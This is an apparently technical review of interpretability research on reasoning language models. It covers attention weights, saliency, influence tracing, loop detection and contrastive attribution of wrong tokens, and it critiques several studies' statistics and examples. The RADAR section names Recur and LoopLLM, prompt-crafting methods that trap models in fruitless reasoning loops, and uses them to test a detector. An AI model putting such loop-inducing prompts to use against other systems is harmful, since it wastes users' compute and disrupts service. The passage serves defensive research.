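The gains are probably less certain than Xu and colleagues report in their preprint. For gpt-oss-20b at medium effort on AIME25, they give 95% intervals of 58.0% to 66.0% without StepFlow and 65.2% to 73.2% with it. They say they computed these intervals by resampling problems, but a margin of 4 points is about what one would get by treating all 480 runs as independent. Competition problems differ greatly in difficulty, so resampling just 30 of them should give a much wider interval. The narrow interval helps show whether the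 model improved on these 30 problems, but not whether it would improve on new ones.

### Settings and step boundaries

Xu and colleagues chose α by trying three values on AIME24 and GPQA-D, then used the chosen value for all benchmarks. They compared layer ranges on AIME25 and GPQA-D. The gains on these three benchmarks were therefore not measured purely on unseen problems, but tuning is unlikely to explain most of the result. The models did better than their unmodified versions with all three values of α, and R1-Distill 32B scored 7.4 points above its baseline on AIME25 even with the worst layer range.

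The sensitivity test for α does not match the main result. For gpt-oss-20b on GPQA-D, accuracy in the test ranged from 67.5% to 68.1% across values of α that included the chosen one, but the main result at that value is 70.3%.

Moving the Bridge's floor anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5 changed accuracy by less than a point on AIME24 and GPQA-D. If neglect of the question were causing errors, one might expect a floor of 0.5 to have a different effect from a floor of 0.1. Perhaps a little extra attention to the question is enough, or perhaps something other than the amount of attention makes the difference.

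Step boundaries matter much more. In one test on GPQA-D, Xu and colleagues moved, removed or added boundaries, and finally replaced all of them with random ones:

| Boundaries | R1-Distill 32B | gpt-oss-20b | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected by the usual rule | 64.5 | 70.3 | 63.3 |
| Shifted by 3 tokens | 64.0 | 69.5 | 62.7 |
| A quarter removed | 63.3 | 69.2 | 62.1 |
| A quarter added | 63.1 | 68.9 | 62.0 |
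| Half removed and half added | 62.8 | 67.5 | 60.5 |
| Random | 62.5 | 66.8 | 59.5 |
| No StepFlow | 62.1 | 65.2 | 58.1 |

With random boundaries, accuracy falls by 3.5 points for gpt-oss-20b and 3.8 for QwQ. Only R1-Distill 32B stays within the maximum drop of 2.0 points that the preprint reports. The three models keep between a sixth and a third of their gains.

This contradicts the claim that StepFlow is robust to bad boundaries, but it strengthens the case that steps matter. The Bridge depends only on where the question, the reasoning and the answer segment begin and end, so bad step boundaries should affect only the Injection. Consistent with this, gpt-oss-20b scores 66.8% with random boundaries, almost the same as the 66.7% it reached with the Bridge alone. The Injection apparently helps only at the start of a real step.

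It is less clear whether the injection helps by carrying information forward. The start of a step affects what the model does next, so even a small disturbance there could have a large effect, whatever its content. A useful control would be to inject a random vector of the same size, or the average of an unrelated step, at the real step boundaries.

### Testing the causal reading

The saliency maps inspired StepFlow, but the method doesn't act on saliency scores. The Bridge changes only attention weights, so the question's saliency score stays near zero in any head that copies nothing useful from the question. The Injection adds a vector without directly changing any attention weight. A gain in accuracy could therefore come from something the maps don't measure.

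Xu and colleagues checked the maps after the repair. Across the AIME25 problems that the models had got wrong, the reasoning relied less on itself and more on the question in the shallow layers, and the answer segment relied less on itself in the deep layers. The shallow changes are largely a direct result of the repair, because the Bridge moves attention from the reasoning to the question. The deep change is more interesting because StepFlow does not modify deep attention weights. But the repaired model also writes a different text, which alone can change the map.

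A cleaner test would keep the text fixed by feeding the model the failed AIME trace up to "−468", with and without StepFlow, and comparing the probabilities of "+" and "sin". The explanation would be much more convincing if StepFlow made "+" more likely at that position and strengthened the links to the two copies of "36".

Xu and colleagues call the causal link between the patterns and the gains "suggestive rather than formally proved". But they argue that StepFlow's effects are too specific to come from a generic disturbance that happens to help. Their three reasons are all weaker than they seem.

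One reason is that each component is stronger on the benchmarks where the other is weaker. But in the ablation, their scores differ by only half a point on each benchmark. The components work better together than alone, but two unrelated improvements might as well.

StepFlow also works best in the predicted layers, but the test compared them only with wider ranges. It did not include the Bridge in the deep layers, the Injection in the shallow ones, or changes to the middle layers alone. The narrower ranges may work better simply because changing fewer layers disturbs the model less.

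The remaining argument is based on the kinds of error that StepFlow corrects. Xu and colleagues sorted by hand the AIME problems that the unmodified model got wrong and the repaired model got right:

| Kind of error | R1-Distill 32B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic result not carried forward | 38% | 30% |
| Forgotten premise | 34% | 42% |
| Skipped step | 18% | 14% |
| Conceptual error | 10% | 14% |

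In both models, the first two kinds make up 72% of the corrections. But the preprint reports 60 corrected problems, which is the total in AIME24 and AIME25 combined. The unmodified models already solved most of these problems, so StepFlow can't have corrected all 60. The percentages don't fit a total of 60 either, because no whole number of problems out of 60 rounds to 34%. All eight percentages would fit 50 cases per model, which may have been individual runs rather than problems.

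Even with the right count, the table wouldn't show that StepFlow targets lost information, because it omits how common each kind of error was to begin with. If a tenth of all the errors were conceptual, StepFlow would be correcting conceptual errors as often as any others. Running the unmodified model again could produce a similar table, since dropped terms are often chance errors, while misunderstandings tend to recur. Sorting the errors that a second ordinary run corrects by type would provide a comparison.

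One of the preprint's examples of a successful repair is also faulty. The problem is to find the ratio of the equilibrium temperatures of two exoplanets whose orbital periods are in the ratio 3.5 to 2. Temperature varies as the period to the power −1/3, so the ratio is (2/3.5)^(1/3), or about 0.83, which is option C. The preprint marks B, 0.75, as correct. The trace without StepFlow contains the right expression but is labelled A. The trace with StepFlow reaches 0.833 but gives B as the answer.

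Xu and colleagues say that the unmodified model dropped an exponent, but the exponents in its printed trace are correct. The options may have been in a different order during the test, which would explain the answer letters. As printed, the two traces contain the same physics, so StepFlow has no lost information to restore. The proceedings version may correct such slips.

The failures that Xu and colleagues describe are more informative. In the rhombus problem, StepFlow left the restriction to axis-aligned shapes in place. In a problem from AIME25, the model dropped an absolute value in the third step and built the next three steps on the resulting wrong constraint. StepFlow made the model carry that constraint forward more reliably. A stronger connection to a mistaken step may make it harder for a model to notice its mistake and start again.

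## Reading attention weights without gradients

Scoring a whole trace with gradients takes a backward pass for every token. Attention weights take much less extra computation, because the model already computes them for each token it generates. They also don't require a loss, so a monitoring program can read them before the model generates the next token. Efficient implementations usually discard the weights during generation, but one extra forward pass over the finished trace recovers all of them.

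Attention weights alone show how strongly a head attends to each position, but not what the vector there contained or whether the copied information affected the output.

### Large weights that mean little

In many models, heads give much of their attention to the first token of the input, often a beginning-of-text marker. Researchers call such a token an *attention sink*. The usual explanation is that a head's weights must add up to 1 even when there is nothing worth copying, and every later position can attend to the first token. Zhang and colleagues found sinks in all three R1-based models they studied, so training on reasoning traces had not removed them.

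Sinks can distort comparisons between segments. Suppose a head gives 40% of its attention to the first token, 5% to the question and 55% to the reasoning. Counting the first token as part of the question raises the question's share from 5% to 45%. If that share later falls to 30%, the drop could come entirely from the first token, with attention to the rest of the question unchanged. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the first token as a separate segment.

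Long segments also receive more attention simply because they are long. While R1-Llama-8B wrote its answer, one head in the lowest layer spread its attention almost evenly over punctuation, prepositions and similar tokens, which made it seem to focus on the reasoning.

A large weight may also multiply a small vector, as it did for token A in the earlier example. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector, ‖α · f(x)‖, where α is the attention weight and f(x) is the vector that the head copies from the token. In the example, this length is 0.06 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.40 for C. According to *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025), the 2020 paper gave evidence that frequent tokens often get high weights but have short vectors.

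This correction needs no gradient, but it measures only how much a head adds to the residual stream, and later layers may not use what it adds. It also gives attention sinks a low score, although masking one can change the output considerably, as masking token A did.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. The early experiments mostly used older networks instead of transformers, typically LSTMs. An LSTM is a recurrent network that reads a text word by word and updates a running state. A single attention layer then averaged the states for all words, and a classifier used the average to decide, for example, whether a film review was positive.

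Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They found little support for either expectation. The rank correlation between attention weights and gradients, where 1 means perfect agreement, averaged between 0.08 and 0.47 depending on the task. Shuffling the weights often barely changed the output. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that gave nearly the same prediction, and they often found them. For one negative review, the model attended to "waste", but it gave the same prediction when they moved the attention to "was".

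In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) removed parts of a document from the attention layer and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1. In models that attend to whole sentences, removing the sentence with the largest weight changed the decision in only about 9% to 14% of documents. They then removed items in order of importance until the decision changed. Ranking the items by gradient usually required fewer removals than ranking them by attention weight, and ranking them by the product of the two often required slightly fewer still.

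Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to Jain and Wallace's search for alternative attention weights, which chose new weights separately for each text. A real model has to compute the weights for every text with one set of parameters, so Wiegreffe and Pinter trained entire models to reproduce the original predictions with different weights. This worked on all four datasets they kept, although the weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found.

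They then gave the weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights evidently emphasized informative words. The alternatives did as well as the originals on only one of the four datasets.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also showed that some tasks are unsuitable for settling the dispute. When they forced a news classifier to attend equally to all words, its score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. If a model doesn't need its attention layer, changing the attention weights will make little difference.

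Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible account of a prediction from a faithful one, which describes how the model reached it. Only a faithful account helps find the cause of an error, and they concede that the alternative weights are a reason for caution about treating attention as a faithful explanation.

Linear algebra also gives a reason to expect that different weights can produce the same output. Suppose a head attends to 10,000 tokens and copies a vector of 128 numbers from each. To keep the output unchanged, the 10,000 weights must satisfy 128 conditions, plus one more because they must add up to 1. That leaves at least 9,871 independent ways to change the weights without changing the output. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) separates the part of the weights that affects the output from the part that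 does not, and finds that changing the first part changes the predictions.

Some of these findings probably apply to current language models. In Jain and Wallace's experiments, attention agreed much better with gradients, with average correlations of 0.48 to 0.84, when the network did not mix information between words before the attention layer. Serrano and Smith also found that attention ranked items about as well as gradients in models without such mixing. Transformers mix information between positions in every layer, so a large weight on a word in an upper layer may reflect information that came from other positions, as might be true of the word "Sine" in the AIME trace.

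The finding that large changes in attention hardly matter is less likely to generalise, because a calculation may depend on a single number, whereas a film review usually shows its tone in many places. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, cite earlier evidence that equal attention weights severely harm translation models, while random weights make little difference in text classification.

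Attention weights are also never negative, so they can't show whether a token supported or opposed the prediction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, removed the input that each of nine explanation methods rated most important and checked whether the model's confidence fell. With raw attention, confidence often rose, so the input rated most important had been lowering it. Raw attention had this problem more than the other methods, and multiplying the weights by gradients greatly reduced it. Their models included two transformers that answer questions about images. A head in the AIME trace that attends strongly to +36sinθ might still be making "+" less likely.

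More attention doesn't guarantee more influence on what a language model writes. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five texts inserted into the context of a failing model. In 36 matched cases, the text that received the most attention had no effect on the model's behaviour, and the only text that had an effect received less. Attention mostly followed how unexpected the wording was.

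Bastings and Filippova conclude that developers who want to know which inputs mattered should use saliency methods, since a backward pass takes little compute. This is good advice for explaining a single wrong token, but when mapping a long trace, attention can still be a sensible way to choose which connections to test.

### Heads that follow the reasoning

Much of the interesting structure disappears when researchers average attention over all heads. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked at individual heads in their three R1-based models while the models wrote their answer segments. They used 100 competition problems from MATH-500 and 100 everyday requests, and ranked the heads by how much attention the answer gave to the reasoning. The top ten heads in each model were mostly in the middle layers:

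| Model | Layers with most of the top heads |
|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 8–16 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 14–22 |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 12–20 |

Zhang and colleagues call these *reasoning-focus heads*. They plotted one head per model on a few problems. As the model wrote its answer, the head's focus typically moved through the reasoning in order, often stopping near a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", where the model began checking its work. Some plots showed several parallel lines, as if the head were following more than one version of the solution.

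Length alone can't produce such a pattern, because a head that spreads its attention evenly has no moving focus. But an answer segment often restates the solution in the same order and in similar words, so a head that attends to similar text could also produce this pattern. The best-known heads of this kind are *induction heads*, which attend to what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Zhang and colleagues found little overlap between their top ten heads and the ten strongest induction heads, which is some evidence that the two groups do different things.

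One of these heads revealed the error "C is 0", mentioned at the beginning, where the constant term C should have been −24. Averaged over all heads, the attention at "C is 0" went mostly to nearby words. But head 2 in layer 16 of the smallest model gave about five times the average attention to the remark about 0r³, so Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model confused the two zeros.

The printed trace suggests that the mistake happened earlier. Just before the remark about 0r³, the model combines the terms and writes 0r³ + 6r² − 4r. The −24 is already missing, so "C is 0" correctly describes the expression above it. The head's behavior at "C is 0" can't explain the earlier omission. An analysis of the lost constant should start right after "−4r" in the combined expression, where the model should have written "− 24". The head's attention may still show why the model didn't correct the mistake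 when it returned to the constant.

The patching test with pentagons and hexagons used a separate, artificial task with dozens of question pairs. Zhang and colleagues gave both traces in a pair the same length and closing phrase, so that each patched vector came from the matching position. The information seemed to move from the reasoning to the answer at roughly the same depth as the layers containing the reasoning-focus heads.

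We would expect this if these heads carried the information to the answer. But the experiment replaced the whole residual stream at a position, so any head in those layers could be responsible. The effect was also stronger when the reasoning and the answer used the same tag around the result, which Zhang and colleagues think may have activated induction heads. Knocking out the reasoning-focus heads, and separately an equal number of other heads from the same layers, would show whether the reasoning-focus heads have a special role.

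### Following influence through several steps

Attention from an answer to the reasoning shows only direct connections. If the answer draws on step b, and step b drew on step a, then a may have influenced the answer even if the attention from the answer to a is zero. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) presents *FlowTracer*, which follows attention from the question to the answer through everything in between. Dong, Li and colleagues developed it to give important tokens more weight during training, but the calculation can also be used to analyse a finished trace.

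FlowTracer treats each token as a point in a graph. A link from token i to a later token k has weight W_ik, the attention that k gives to i, averaged over heads and middle layers. The weight of a route is the product of its links. The method first calculates h(i), the total weight of all routes from token i to the answer. For every token in the answer, h is 1. For the others, working backwards from the end,

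h(i) = Σ_{k>i} W_ik · h(k)

It then rescales the links so that only influence that reaches the answer counts:

W′_ik = W_ik · h(k) / h(i)

Tokens with h(i) = 0 have no route to the answer and drop out. For every other token before the answer, the rescaled links to later tokens add up to

Σ_{k>i} W′_ik = (1 / h(i)) · Σ_{k>i} W_ik · h(k) = h(i) / h(i) = 1

Everything that flows into a token therefore flows out again, a property called *flow conservation*. FlowTracer starts with one unit of flow, divided equally among the question tokens, and passes it along the rescaled links. The flow arriving at token k is

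f(k) = Σ_{i<k} f(i) · W′_ik

where the sum includes the starting flow if k is part of the question. Since flow only moves forward and none of it disappears on the way, exactly one unit ends up in the answer.

Consider a question q, two steps a and b, and an answer s, with these attention weights:

| Link | Weight |
|---|---|
| q → a | 0.5 |
| q → b | 0.3 |
| q → s | 0.05 |
| a → b | 0.2 |
| a → s | 0.1 |
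| b → s | 0.6 |

Working backwards gives

h(b) = 0.6

h(a) = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.22

h(q) = 0.5 × 0.22 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.34

Step a carries 0.5 × 0.22 / 0.34, or 32%, of the flow. Step b receives 0.3 × 0.6 / 0.34, or 53%, directly from the question. It also receives 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.22, or 55%, of the flow through a, which adds 18% of the total and brings b's share to 71%. The two shares add up to more than 100% because some of the flow passes through both steps.

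Only 13% of the attention that s gives to the other three points goes to a. The 32% figure is larger because more than half of a's influence reaches the answer through b. Dong and colleagues rank tokens by the sum of incoming and outgoing flow. Because flow is conserved, this sum is 2f(k) for every token before the answer, so the order stays the same.

Flow conservation is a problem when researchers are looking for lost information. If all three links from q were a hundred times weaker, h(q) would fall from 0.34 to 0.0034, but the flows through a and b would still be 32% and 71%. With several question tokens, each starts with the same amount of flow, so a condition that the model almost ignored sends as much flow to the answer as one it used constantly. Finding the loss therefore means comparing h between traces, but FlowTracer cancels h out.

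Both h and the flow also depend on position. If every token spread its attention evenly over the tokens before it and the answer were a single token, the recursion would give h(i) = 1/i. In the reasoning, the flow would also be inversely proportional to position, so token 1,000 would receive a tenth as much flow as token 100. Comparisons between two traces should again use tokens at similar positions.

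### Masking tokens with high flow

To test whether the flow identifies important tokens, Dong and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K problems. They masked 20% of the tokens so that information could not pass forward from them, and let the model regenerate its solution. They counted how often the answer changed and how often it went from right to wrong or wrong to right.

| Masked tokens | Answer changed | Correctness reversed |
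|---|---|---|
| Highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
| Random | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |

The ranking clearly contains information about which tokens matter. But the large gap between the first two columns is odd. Each GSM8K problem has one right answer, so if an answer changes but its correctness doesn't, it must have been wrong both times. That would mean the model got at least 31% of the problems wrong to begin with, unless the first column also counts changes in format.

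It is less clear that high-flow tokens matter because they carry information. They are typically punctuation marks, line breaks, operators and recurring variable names. Attention heads may use some of these as attention sinks, and masking a sink can disrupt the model even if the sink carried no information. High-flow tokens may also tend to come early, and masking an early token can affect more of what the model writes afterwards.

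The test also doesn't show that following attention through several steps is better than reading raw attention. Showing that would require a comparison with masking the 20% of tokens that receive the most direct attention. Dong and colleagues made a similar comparison only in their training experiments, where they gave selected tokens more weight. For Qwen3-8B with traces of up to about 1,000 tokens, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was 39.4% with ordinary training, 41.3% when raw attention selected the tokens and 43.4% with FlowTracer.

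FlowTracer beat raw attention by an average of 0.8 to 2.1 points across two models and two trace lengths. Some caution is appropriate because the results contain at least one copying error. For the 4B model, all ten benchmark scores of a method that selects tokens by correlation are identical to scores listed for two other methods.

Most of the benefit in training came from structural tokens. With the 4B model, giving extra weight only to high-flow delimiters such as punctuation brought average accuracy to 38.8%, compared with 39.4% for the full method and 37.1% for ordinary training. Selecting only from content words and symbols gave 37.6%. These results are compatible with a real flow of information, because a punctuation mark's vector can hold a summary of the preceding sentence. But someone tracing a lost sine term would learn that a comma was important without learning what information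 its vector held.

### Building the graph from other scores

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace influence from the output back to the prompt. Their method, *CAGE*, can build the links in its graph from any score that measures how earlier text affects a later token or sentence, so it doesn't depend on attention weights. One such score measures how much the log-probability of a later sentence falls when end-of-text tokens replace an earlier one.

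CAGE sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their total, so the links *into* each generated sentence add up to 1. If the matrix A contains these links, the total influence along all routes is

A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The first term covers direct links, the second routes with one sentence in between, and so on. The series ends because every link leads from earlier to later text.

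For the attention weights in the example above, this calculation gives step a 45% influence on the answer and step b 80%, compared with 32% and 71% in FlowTracer. The incoming weights add up to less than 1 because tokens also attend to themselves and to text outside the graph. In FlowTracer, this missing attention reduces the influence passed along each link, so long routes count for less. CAGE first rescales the incoming weights to add up to 1. Neither choice follows from how the model works, so small differences between such percentages mean little.

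CAGE is better suited than FlowTracer to finding a forgotten premise. It divides up the influence that each sentence receives, so a premise that no later sentence drew on gets a small share, whereas FlowTracer gives every question token the same starting flow. But as with normalised saliency scores, a share can also fall because other sources became stronger.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the usual approach, which adds up the prompt's direct links to the output and ignores the sentences in between. In their *faithfulness tests*, they replaced the prompt's sentences with end-of-text tokens one at a time, starting with the one rated most important, and measured the probability of the original output after each replacement. If the ranking is good, the probability falls early, so a smaller area under its curve is better.

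The evaluation covered four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, five kinds of score and two versions of the test. CAGE did better in all 80 comparisons in the main results, with an average improvement of 16% on maths problems and 11% on two tasks that require finding facts in a text. The gain depends greatly on the underlying score. On one fact-finding task, CAGE reduced the area for Qwen3 8B from 0.207 to 0.159 with the sentence-replacement score, but only from 0.235 to 0.232 with a score that multiplies attention by gradients.

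The 40% average gain in the paper's summary comes from another test, which counts how many relevant prompt sentences receive roughly an equal share of the influence. Walker and Ewetz added distractors to the maths problems, but each was only the words "Unrelated sentence." A model can ignore those far more easily than a plausible but irrelevant condition.

These tests all evaluate the ranking of the prompt's sentences. None of them deletes a reasoning step, so they give little evidence about which steps the influence passed through. Two graphs could connect the steps very differently and still give each prompt sentence the same total influence. To check whether influence passed through the derivation of +36sinθ, a researcher would have to mask or change that derivation.

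Walker and Ewetz set negative scores to zero because negative values can cancel out or grow unstable along long routes. This also removes evidence that one part of the text worked against the output. If the sine term reached the right position but something else outweighed it, the negative scores would be among the most useful.

### Detecting loops while the model writes

Attention is available during generation, so it can also show when a trace is starting to go wrong. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) presents *RADAR*, a method for detecting repetitive loops and other reasoning that no longer makes progress.

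RADAR tracks how the model divides its attention between the prompt and its own text. It also measures how similarly the model distributes its attention over the words in these two parts. A small classifier uses the trend of the first measure, the level of the second and the length of the text so far to assign the trace to one of four states: direct answering, useful reflection, excessive reflection or persistent looping.

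Across five models, RADAR chose the right state 89.8% of the time on average. The next table shows the average token position at which it raised an alarm. The alarm thresholds apply to the combined probability of excessive reflection and looping. Recur and LoopLLM are methods for writing prompts that trap a model in fruitless reasoning. The last row uses questions that lack a necessary condition.

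| Source of the loop | Repetition begins | Alarm at 50% | Alarm at 70% | Alarm at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recur | 994 | 75 | 267 | 1,911 |
| LoopLLM | 2,141 | 997 | 1,269 | 2,461 |
| Missing condition | 4,447 | 450 | 735 | 1,599 |

With a threshold of 70% or lower, the alarm came hundreds of tokens before the repetition. For Recur, the 50% alarm came after 75 tokens, which is so early that the classifier may be recognising the type of prompt rather than a developing loop. It could do this because the examples of the four states came from different sources: school maths for direct answers, graduate-level science for useful reflection, and attacks or defective questions for the other two. Comparing looping and non-looping attempts at the same prompt would separate these explanations. The table also includes only successful attacks, so it doesn't show how often each threshold would cause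 a false alarm.

The meaning of the attention trend is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues define their first measure as the share of attention on the prompt, but their printed formula sums the attention on the generated text. Their discussion of the results uses both readings. The classifier can work either way, but the explanation of why loops develop depends on which reading is right.

They also tried to stop the loops by changing attention directly. When RADAR raises an alarm, their method adjusts the prompt's share of attention in selected layers to the level expected in normal traces, and reduces attention to repeated words that had become too prominent. The average loop rate fell from 37.0% to 27.2%. Average accuracy on ordinary questions rose from 67.5% to 71.5%, and only one model's accuracy fell, by 0.8 points.

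This is stronger evidence than the classifier's accuracy that attention helps sustain loops, because the experimenters changed the attention themselves. But almost three-quarters of the loops remained, and while the loop rate fell by 16 points in two models, it fell by only 2.4 points in Qwen3.6-27B. All the reported rates are multiples of 0.8%, which suggests 125 prompts per model, so the 2.4-point drop may be only three loops. The tests also used prompts chosen to cause loops, so it remains unknown whether the method helps when a model gets stuck on an ordinary problem. Zhang and colleagues say spontaneous loops were too rare to collect enough of them.

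## Tracing a wrong token to inputs, heads and neurons

Attention weights and unsigned saliency scores don't show whether the tokens a model used favoured the right or wrong continuation, or which parts of the model produced that preference. Other studies trace a single wrong token to the input tokens behind it, then to heads, and finally to neurons.

A component with a high score can play different roles in an error. The error may depend on it, so that removing it restores the right token. It may only pass on a preference for the wrong token that formed earlier. Or it may be one of several components that can each produce the error on their own, so removing just that one changes nothing. Researchers can sometimes tell these roles apart by removing components, but not from the scores.

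### Explaining the choice between two tokens

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, asked why models prefer a wrong token to the right one. They start from the difference between the two logits:

Δ = logit(wrong) − logit(right) = h · (u_wrong − u_right)

Here h is the last internal vector at the position before the error, and u_wrong and u_right are the final matrix's columns for the wrong and right tokens. For the lost sine term, Δ would be the logit of "sin" minus the logit of "+".

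*Layer-wise relevance propagation* then divides Δ among the vectors in the layer below, and so on down to the input tokens. For a sum, the division is obvious. If Δ is 3 + 4 − 2, the three terms receive 3, 4 and −2. For other operations, such as the softmax, special rules substitute a linear approximation around the current input. One backward pass with modified gradients does all of this, and the relevance of a token's vector in any layer is

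R = Σ_k h_k · ∂Δ/∂h_k

where k runs over the numbers in that vector. A token with positive relevance supports the wrong continuation, and one with negative relevance supports the right one. The score therefore keeps the sign that Xu and colleagues discard, and a logit difference doesn't flatten out when the model is confident, as the loss does.

A heatmap shows the relevance of every input token. If the heatmap doesn't explain the error, Tan and colleagues build an *attribution graph*, which also records how relevance passes between positions from layer to layer. This takes a separate calculation for every position, so they batch several copies of the input to handle several positions at once. Batching made the calculation up to 13 times faster for an input of 63 tokens, but only about twice as fast for 1,508 tokens, so long traces remain slow to analyze.

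### Four benchmarks and a strict filter

Tan and colleagues collected failures from four benchmarks. They used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, for three of them and Qwen3-4B for the agent tasks.

| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Usable for the analysis | Average input in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| GAIA2 | Acting as an agent with tools | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
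| MATH | Competition mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

Four language models each proposed a token as the first error, and people checked the result. At least two models chose the same token in only 56% of the MATH failures, or in 88% if choices up to three tokens apart count as agreement. A three-token difference is large for an analysis that has to stop just before the error.

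The analysis also required that replacing the wrong token with the right one bring the model back to a correct solution, which excluded most failures. In about two-thirds of the failures on IFEval and GAIA2, no single-token replacement did this. The analysis therefore covers errors that a single token decides, which may be the easiest to explain. The models wrote extended reasoning only on GAIA2.

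### What the heatmaps and graphs explained

On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the heatmap alone explained most of the errors. Across 57 cases from IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH, it explained 34, or 60%. Roughly 38% of errors had no explanation from either the heatmap or the graph, based on counts from the first round of labelling (3 of 21 on IFEval, 7 of 19 on EvalPlus and 11 of 16 on MATH). The two sets of counts come from different stages of the work, but they suggest that the graph explained few errors that the heatmap had not.

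Deciding whether a case has been explained is partly a matter of judgement. Two annotators labelled each case as explained by the heatmap, explained by the graph, or unexplained. In the first round, they agreed on 71% of the IFEval cases, 50% of the MATH cases and 47% of the EvalPlus cases. After discussing their criteria, they agreed on 88% of 34 EvalPlus cases, but there is no comparable figure for MATH.

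The most common diagnosis was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant token. In one IFEval case, the user asked for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without commas, and Qwen3-0.6B put a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls". The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against a comma, as it clearly did in Qwen3-4B, but it had no such effect in Qwen3-0.6B. In other cases, the model gave too much weight to an irrelevant token. Given a function that should list the even digits between a and b, whichever is larger, the small model began the range with "a" instead of the smaller number, and an earlier "(a" strongly supported this choice.

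"Too little weight" is hard to define without a standard for the right amount. Relevance roughly adds up to Δ, which is positive whenever the model prefers the wrong token, so the input tokens that support the right one are outweighed in every such error. The comparison with larger models has a similar problem. Tan and colleagues found that relevance turned negative in the larger Qwen3 models, especially where these corrected the error, and they take this as evidence of genuine improvement. But Δ becomes negative whenever a model switches to the right token, so total relevance must become negative too. A much larger change in the instruction's relevance than in that of the other text would be more informative, but all three parts of the input they measured became more negative.

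They also tested the scores on 60 failures by masking the highest-scoring tokens one at a time until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This took 1.7 tokens on average, compared with 3.7 for a simpler gradient method, which failed in some cases. Many of these errors evidently depended on one or two input tokens. But any change of token counted as a success, even if the new token was also wrong. The test also provides little evidence about the most common diagnosis, that a token had too little influence, because checking that would require strengthening the token rather than masking it.

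In one example, a user asked the model to repeat a request word for word and then suggest product names in double angle brackets. After repeating the request, the model should have written "<<", but it wrote "First", a word from the instructions, which led by 5.25 logits. The heatmap showed substantial support for both tokens. The graph added that support for "<<" more than doubled at layer 16 and briefly overtook support for "First", which then gained more in layers 18 to 23. So the relevant information had arrived but something else outweighed it, which is one of the three possible explanations of the lost sine term.

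### Why many mathematical errors stay unexplained

In one MATH failure, Qwen3-0.6B had written that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, then gave the next digit as 0. The value is 1.4148, so that digit should have been 1. Both numbers needed for the calculation are in the text, and a heatmap can show that the model used them, but not how it calculated the power, which is presumably where the error occurred.

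The graph doesn't help much either, because it adds up the relevance of all the numbers in a vector, so opposing contributions cancel out. Tan and colleagues think explaining such errors will require following single neurons, which they leave to future work.

In another MATH case, most of the relevance came from the beginning-of-text marker and very little from the written reasoning. They conclude that the model had a built-in bias towards the wrong token. That is possible, but the marker is also the usual attention sink, so it might receive similar relevance when the model is right. Comparing this case with a correct solution to a similar problem would help check this.

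### Long problems with a few recurring errors

To study individual heads, researchers need many examples of the same mistake. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses seven tasks that can be made longer without making any single step harder. One is a parity task that lists up to 50 people who either flip a coin or don't, and the model has to work out which side ends up on top. Others include multiplying long numbers, counting objects and tracing a short program.

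Errors were concentrated at a few positions. On the 50-step parity task, 78.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors were wrong names, such as "Alexander" where the problem has "Matthew". In three-digit by six-digit multiplication, 96.3% of the errors came from choosing the wrong digit to multiply by or shifting a partial result by the wrong number of places. Many of these mistakes are failures to copy the right item from the problem, so they resemble the lost sine term more than a faulty calculation.

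Li and colleagues suggest that longer problems intensify a conflict between correct and faulty mechanisms inside the model. Falling accuracy alone doesn't show this, because accuracy would fall with length even if the error rate per step stayed constant. The model solved 46.2% of the 50-step parity problems, which corresponds to getting each step right 98.5% of the time. At that rate, it would solve about 86% of the 10-step problems. Testing the hypothesis requires checking whether the error rate per step rises with length.

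### Heads that write the answer

To follow a preference through the layers, Li and colleagues used the *logit lens*. It applies the model's final matrix to an intermediate vector v, as if the remaining layers didn't exist:

p = softmax(v · W)

This gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. When the model output a wrong name, both that name and the right one ranked below 10,000th in the lower layers and entered the top ten around layers 20 to 26 of 28.

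They then looked for *answer-writing heads*, which add a token directly to the residual stream at the last position. They scored each head by the fraction of the token's logit-lens probability that was lost when they subtracted the head's output. If the probability falls from 0.05 to 0.01, the score is 0.8. A few heads scored about 0.8. Six of the ten strongest heads in wrong predictions were also among the ten strongest in correct ones.

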